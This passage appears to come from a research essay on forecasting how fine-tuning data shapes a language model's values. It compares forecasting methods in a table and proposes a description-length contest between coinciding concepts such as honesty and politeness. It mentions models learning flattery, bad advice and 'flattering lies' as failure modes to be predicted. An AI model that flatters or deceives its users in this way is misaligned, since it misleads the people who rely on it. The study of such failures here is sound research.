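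| Vectors for values (Liu and colleagues) | Answers for and against each value, and the model's activations | How training on one value affects another | Rank correlation 0.45 | 0.05 for written descriptions, 0.89 at most for a symmetric forecast |
| Features in preference pairs (Bhalla and colleagues) | The data and a sparse autoencoder for the model | Which features will become more common in answers | R² 0.9 | 0.58 for the version specific to each kind of prompt |
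| Line between domains (Mukherjee and colleagues) | Results from other models and the trained model's rate in one domain | The rate in another domain | Median R² 0.67 for bad advice and 0.94 for flattery on new models | At least 0.9 for models included in the fit |
| Distance from the default persona (Zhao and colleagues) | The model's activations under each prompt | How closely a behavior stays tied to its training prompt | Correlation 0.72 and 0.59 | 0 if distance were irrelevant |

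### Two concepts that coincide

None of these methods predicts which of two coinciding concepts a model will learn. In the earlier example, where approved answers are both honest and polite, they would not show whether the trained model will prefer a blunt truth or a flattering lie.

A language model that reads the data can notice that both honesty and politeness fit, but the benchmark has separate questions for each failure mode and none that require the model to choose between concepts. Liu and colleagues' forecast depends on the similarity between the vectors for honesty and politeness, which come from separate examples, so it would be the same whether or not the honest answers in the training data were polite. The average activation of the training data presumably reflects both concepts, so adding it to the model's activations would push the model towards both. Bhalla and colleagues'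 method would forecast that both will increase, because features for both are more active in the preferred answers. That forecast could be right on every prompt like the training prompts without predicting what the model does when honesty and politeness conflict. The other two rules start from a known trait and forecast only how far it spreads.

A forecaster can score well without being able to predict which concept a model will learn. In Chen and colleagues' benchmark, the choice of dataset affected the outcome more than the choice of model or failure mode did, so a forecaster can do fairly well by recognizing bad data. But when two concepts fit the same data equally well, the data alone can't show which one a model will learn. For example, two copies of Llama learned different values from the same chats about cheese, so a forecaster who saw only those chats could not have been right about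 both.

### How description length could enter the contest

Testing a description-length forecast requires a contest built on pairs of concepts, and Liu and colleagues' preference data could be used to make one. A judge model has already labeled 275,377 pairs of answers by which answer better fits one or more of the 66 values. For any two values, an experimenter could train a model on pairs where both values favor the same answer, then test it on conflict examples, the pairs where they favor different answers.

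The forecaster would calculate a description length for each value on the untrained model, using labels that show which of two answers fits the value better. This requires other answer pairs, in which the two values vary independently, because both values give the same labels on the ambiguous training set.

To compete on AUROC and Brier score, the forecaster also has to turn relative extractability into a probability. With $L_s$ and $L_t$ for the description lengths of the spurious and the target value, one simple choice is

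$$P(\text{model follows the target}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + b \log_2 (L_s/L_t))}}$$

where $a$ and $b$ come from earlier pairs of values. If $a$ were 0 and $b$ were 1, a ratio of 0.40 would give a probability of 21%, and a ratio of 2.5 would give 79%. The experimenter would then fine-tune with several seeds and compare the forecast with the typical run.

The forecast should be more accurate than the predictions of a frontier model given the training data and the names of both values, since that model may correctly predict that politeness is easier to learn than honesty. It should also be more accurate than a prediction made by fine-tuning a small model on the same data. This second baseline would probably be harder to beat, given how well effects carried over between models in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Errors by the judge could bias the comparison, because a value that the judge labels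 inconsistently will have a long code even if the model represents it clearly.

The computation required limits which version of description length makes sense. The training portions in Voita and Titov's online code add up to about the size of the whole dataset. If the forecaster trains the entire model each time, as Lovering and colleagues did, measuring two values therefore takes about as much computation as two full fine-tuning runs. Fine-tuning the model once on the real data and looking at its answers would take less. Frozen probes avoid most of this computation, but less evidence supports them.
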